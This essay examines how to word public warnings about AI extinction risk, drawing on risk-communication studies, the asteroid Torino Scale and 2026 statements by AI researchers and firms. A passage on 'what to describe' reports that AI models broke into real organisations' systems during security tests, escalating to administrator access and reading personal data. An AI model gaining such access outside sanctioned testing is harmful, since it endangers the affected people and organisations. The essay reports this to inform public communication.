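There is only one planet, so extinction can have no comparison case like Italy. If governments slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, sceptics will say the danger was never real, and those who warned of it will take the credit. The absence of a catastrophe alone won't prove either side right.

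### When a predicted date passes

Developments Today's *The Credibility Crisis* argues that the AI industry has already cried wolf too often and that constant warnings without "real-world verification" have eroded trust, but it offers no data. Coxon's post still spread widely after three years of prominent warnings, and about half of Americans that week thought AI leaders meant what they said. The summer's break-ins also confirmed some of the warnings about hacking. But few of the dates that speakers have given for catastrophe have passed.

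Several warnings will soon reach their dates. The six to twelve months that Amodei gave for a possible takeover of the internet end by September 2027, and Coxon's date was the end of the decade. Both were describing what could happen, but many listeners will remember only the date.

A decade without disaster is only weak evidence against a warning that put the risk low. Suppose a listener thinks Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years, taken as exactly 10 percent, is as likely to be right as a sceptic's 1 percent. If ten years pass safely, she should still give Hubinger's figure a 48 percent chance of being right, because it implied a 90 percent chance of a safe decade. Even someone who correctly saw a 10 percent chance of disaster every year would have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.9 to the tenth power), and by then people would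 probably have stopped taking that person seriously.

The road-salting experiment suggests that stating a probability protects a forecaster's reputation, since a mild night doesn't refute a 20 percent chance of ice. But the participants saw many nights and could learn that the forecasts were roughly right, whereas nobody can check warnings about advanced AI against many decades of outcomes.

It is also unfair to judge extinction warnings by their track record, because nobody would be left to record one that came true, so every past warning will look like a false alarm. A fairer test is how accurately the same people predicted AI capabilities in the meantime. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* judges that AI has advanced at roughly the pace Amodei expected, give or take a year or two, and faster than that in coding. That is a good record for a forecast made years ahead. But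 a year or two is a large error in a warning about 2030, and someone who is right about the pace of progress may still be wrong about the danger.

Speakers who name an early date may also damage other people's credibility. If 2030 passes safely, listeners who had heard that AI would kill everyone by then may stop believing anyone who warns about 2040, including people who never mentioned 2030. The tornado research suggests that some would still listen. But it may not apply as well to AI, because heeding a tornado warning means spending half an hour in a cellar, while heeding many AI warnings would mean slowing down a whole industry.

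## How to word a warning: the options compared

Someone who believes AI could kill everyone has to decide how to word the warning. Researchers have tested some wordings in warnings about AI and others only in warnings about other hazards. A few seem to be untested.

| Choice of wording | Status |
|---|---|
| The odds in words or in numbers | Tested on other hazards |
| One number, or separate numbers for capability and harm | Untested, though a similar choice has been tested on infections |
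| "AI will" or "AI could, if" | Untested on AI, but tested on bans and other new rules |
| A single date or a range | Untested |
| A measured ability or an imagined scenario | Untested |
| Extinction or a smaller disaster | Tested on AI |
| The threat alone, or with an action and an actor | Action tested on AI and other hazards, actor untested |
| "The AI wants" or "the developers built" | Tested on AI |

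### Odds in words or in numbers

Chivers reported that Paul Christiano warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI. One reader could have taken that to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent. Organisations that rely on such words often publish definitions, but these differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, in which "likely" means a chance of 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority, and 60 to 90 percent for NATO.

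Most members of the public do not interpret the IPCC's probability words as its scientists intend. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people eight sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, overestimating "very unlikely" and underestimating "very likely."

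One group had the panel's table of definitions, while another saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the first group, 27 percent understood the words as intended, compared with 40 percent in the second, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Putting a number beside the word works better than providing a table, but most people still misread the sentences.

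Extinction warnings usually involve low odds, and people can badly misread the words used for low odds. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies and finds that people take "rare" to mean 10 percent on average. European drug regulators use the word for side effects affecting between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. By the public's usage, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent would describe a fairly rare event, which is surely not what he meant to convey.

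How bad an outcome is also affects how people read the odds. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, weather forecasters in south-east Asia gave the same warning higher numerical odds when the weather would do severe damage. The same vague word might therefore suggest higher odds when it describes extinction than when it describes a power cut.

People also act differently on words and numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 British participants lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price they would accept for each. Some learned the odds as a word, such as "likely", and others as a number, such as 75 percent. At medium and high odds, people given words asked for less. This was true even of those who translated the words correctly, perhaps because they couldn't be sure they had.

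But a lottery ticket is a chance to gain something, and earlier research suggests that people may react differently to vague odds when the odds are low or the outcome is a loss. Extinction is a loss, and most people who estimate its probability give a low number, so the lottery experiment can't show whether a vague warning worries people more or less than a precise one.

Bodenberger and Thommes cite research showing that speakers prefer to express probabilities in words, while listeners prefer to get numbers. One reason speakers prefer words is that a vague forecaster keeps more credibility after a mistake. Listeners who want to hold a forecaster to account should ask for a number.

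### One number or two

A single percentage for AI catastrophe combines the chance that the AI arrives with the chance that it then causes disaster, and leaving out either one can mislead people. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed processed meat as a known cause of cancer, in the same group as tobacco. The announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because the agency had not made clear that it was judging whether processed meat can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026). Eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent, which takes a lifetime risk of 5 percent to about 6 percent.

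"AI could kill everyone" resembles the agency's classification, because it tells people that the harm is possible but not how probable it is.

Giving several numbers can also confuse people. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants about an infection that 58 percent of people would catch from flea bites. Participants who also learned how much each of several kinds of flea contributed, for example 8 percent from one and 10 percent from another, judged the infection less likely than those who saw only the total. Most of the difference came from a minority who overlooked the 58 percent or miscalculated, for example by averaging the small numbers instead of adding them.

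With AI, the mistake might go the other way. Someone who averaged Ann's 50 and 20 percent from the earlier example would get 35 percent instead of 10. The simplest precaution is to give both numbers and the overall chance.

### Conditions and dates

"AI will kill us" leaves listeners nothing to decide, whereas "AI could kill us if companies build it" points to a decision that someone could make differently. In Kristin Laurin's experiments, people objected more to a new restriction when it might still not take effect. This supports the conditional wording, although she studied rules rather than disasters.

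Conditions easily get lost when other people repeat a warning. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) repeated Dario Amodei's timeline of six to twelve months for a possible takeover of the internet, but left out his condition that the AI agents would have to be as misaligned as the group that attacked Hugging Face. A speaker can protect a condition by putting it in the same short sentence as the danger, as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky did in their book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

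A single date is easy to remember and easy to disprove. Suppose a speaker instead gives a 10 percent chance that a dangerous system will exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance that one will by 2040. If 2030 passes without one, she was not wrong, and she needs to lower her estimate for 2040 only a little:

(0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.44

Someone who had said only that a catastrophe would come "by 2030" would have to start again if that year passed without one, with fewer people listening. A range of dates avoids this and also conveys urgency, since a 10 percent chance within four years is high for something so dangerous. But a vague enough range can never be proved wrong, so the speaker should give odds for particular years.

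### How astronomers describe an asteroid

Astronomers have often had to publish small odds of a terrible event. In 1999 they adopted the Torino Scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 based on its chance of hitting Earth and the energy an impact would release. They originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Several asteroids then made frightening headlines before further observations ruled out an impact, and in 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions in calmer language. They changed levels 2 to 4 to "meriting attention by astronomers", with a note that further observations will most likely bring the asteroid down to level 0.

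The new wording had a serious test in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By late January, the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 percent, which put it at level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest it had recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week, the estimate had fallen below 0.01 percent.

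The odds often climb like this before dropping sharply. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a long stretch of space that includes Earth. If Earth takes up about 1 percent of that stretch, and new observations shorten the stretch to a third of its length with Earth still inside, the odds rise to about 3 percent. Further observations usually show that Earth is outside it. Someone who doesn't know this could easily take a rise from 1 to 3 percent as a sign that the odds will keep rising.

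It is hard to tell whether the 2005 wording calmed anyone, because the asteroid was in the news around the world and nobody was reading the old wording for comparison. But readers can learn from the scale how the odds will probably change and who needs to pay attention, and AI warnings rarely include either.

AI researchers can't settle their question with a few weeks of telescope observations, so an estimate of 10 percent might stand for years. But they could copy the astronomers' planning. Astronomers had agreed beforehand that a 1 percent chance of impact would trigger an official warning, and an international group of space agencies began discussing the asteroid soon after the chance passed that level. Hubinger's estimate was ten times as high, for a far worse disaster, but governments had not agreed to act at that or any other figure.

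But one researcher's judgement would be a poor trigger for government action. The asteroid's odds came from measurements of its orbit, and governments could likewise base a trigger for AI on measured abilities, as Anthropic does with its own warning thresholds. However, they would need someone other than the company to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### What to describe and whom to name

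A speaker can describe something AI has already done or something it might do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

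Researchers do not seem to have compared how people respond to such a report and to a story about AI taking over the internet. The report gives people a truer idea of what models can do now, and a sceptic can't dismiss it as science fiction. But it needs a caveat as much as a forecast does. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, and someone who missed this might think they had rebelled. A report of a break-in also doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone, so the speaker has to supply that argument.

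Extinction came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. On jobs and children, stating the risk directly worked better than appealing to consensus. The same may be true of extinction, so a warning that relies on famous signatories could be weaker than one that explains the danger.

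A speaker who mainly fears extinction can also mention lesser disasters. Anthropic used one that investors would understand when it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a single AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Fear-appeal research favours including a remedy along with the threat, but it doesn't show whether it matters who is supposed to act. Still, "Congress should require independent tests" gives a voter something to ask a candidate about, unlike "society must prepare".

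In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human terms made almost no difference to people's beliefs, including their beliefs about blame. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. In one case, a customer found a restaurant closed because its chatbot had given the wrong opening hours. Participants blamed the developer about equally whichever wording they had read.

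Hou and colleagues tested explanatory articles in a single sitting, not slogans such as "the AI wants to kill you". Even if the wording doesn't affect beliefs, "the developers built" has the advantage of naming people who could act differently.

### Three warnings side by side

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, Hubinger's post and one sentence in Anthropic's prospectus all concern human extinction, but they give readers very different information. The statement's signatories asked for the risk to be a global priority. Hubinger put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that Zeteo reproduces. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus sentence in full. In it, Anthropic reports concerns that "sufficiently advanced" AI could pose existential risks "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards".

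| | 2023 statement | Hubinger's post | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI could become able to kill everyone, with no date | At least a 10 percent chance of such AI by 2036 | AI could become able to kill everyone, with no date |
| Inevitability | Nothing explicit, but asks people to reduce the risk, not to stop AI | Nothing | Disaster depends on safeguards, but nothing on whether anyone could stop AI |
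| Action | Make the risk a global priority, with no actor named | None | Safeguards, oversight and security, with no actor named |

Hubinger's post is the most informative of the three about capability, but it is ambiguous. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that he thought "it" was more than 10 percent. He presumably meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, but his words could also mean the chance that AI will become able to. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), has the same ambiguity and omits the decade, so readers can't tell from it how soon AI might become so dangerous.

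The sentence in the prospectus is the most carefully worded, but it doesn't tell investors how likely disaster is. Amodei's own estimate is between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. The sentence also presents disaster as uncertain without presenting powerful AI as uncertain, and elsewhere in the filing Anthropic writes that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy".

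Critics who think warnings are sales pitches could find a better example than the extinction sentence in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders. Ortutay quotes them as writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The founders assert AI's power directly and present the danger as a consequence, while readers of the extinction sentence have to infer the power from the danger.

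### A specimen

Suppose Ann wanted to warn the American public in December 2026. She might write:

> AI could kill everyone on earth if companies build systems that can outwit us before anyone knows how to control them. Today's models can't do that. But during tests this year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations. I think there is about a 50 percent chance that by 2040 someone will build a system capable of killing everyone. If someone does, I think there is about a 20 percent chance that it would, which makes about 10 percent overall. These are my judgements, not measurements, and some researchers would give much lower or higher figures. To reduce the danger, Congress should require independent safety tests before a company trains a more powerful model, and the United States and China should agree on what to do if a model fails. Voters can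 ask candidates whether they support this.

Anyone who believes Ann will think that very powerful AI is as likely as not by 2040. She can't avoid this, because it is her own view and leaving it out would hide half of her reasoning. But she has also told people what today's models can't do, which somebody selling them would have little reason to mention. She would need to recheck that statement whenever a company released a new model.

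Ann doesn't promise that the tests would make AI safe, because METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that tests might miss a danger. Her warning hasn't been tested, and neither have most of the choices behind it. Researchers could include the warning in the six-group experiment on danger and capability.

### What care costs

Ann's warning is more than six times as long as the 2023 statement and less exciting than Hubinger's post, so fewer people may read it and learn from it. Jacob Coxon would probably find it too cautious. He complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

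Reactions to Coxon's resignation seem to support this objection. By 10 September, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views, according to Zeteo. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but that there were many ways AI could go badly for humanity. His post had 506,000 views, about an eightieth as many.

But blunt posts by less prominent people also got far fewer views than Hubinger's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic swore that he and his colleagues were scared, and his post got about 1 million views. His colleague Anna Wang wrote that there was no viable scientific plan, and hers got about 2 million. Judging by those two posts, Wolfe's caution might have lost him between half and three-quarters of his audience. This is a guess, because the posts also differed in timing and author. Hubinger's seniority and quick reply probably explain much of his lead.

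Losing half the audience would still be a real cost. Ann could reduce it by also writing a short version for people who will read nothing else:

> AI could kill everyone if companies build machines smarter than us before they can control them. Today's models can't do that. Governments should require independent safety tests now.

That is 26 words, four more than the 2023 statement. It leaves out the odds and the doubts about them, which she can give to anyone who asks. An editor could still cut it after "everyone", but only by stopping mid-sentence.
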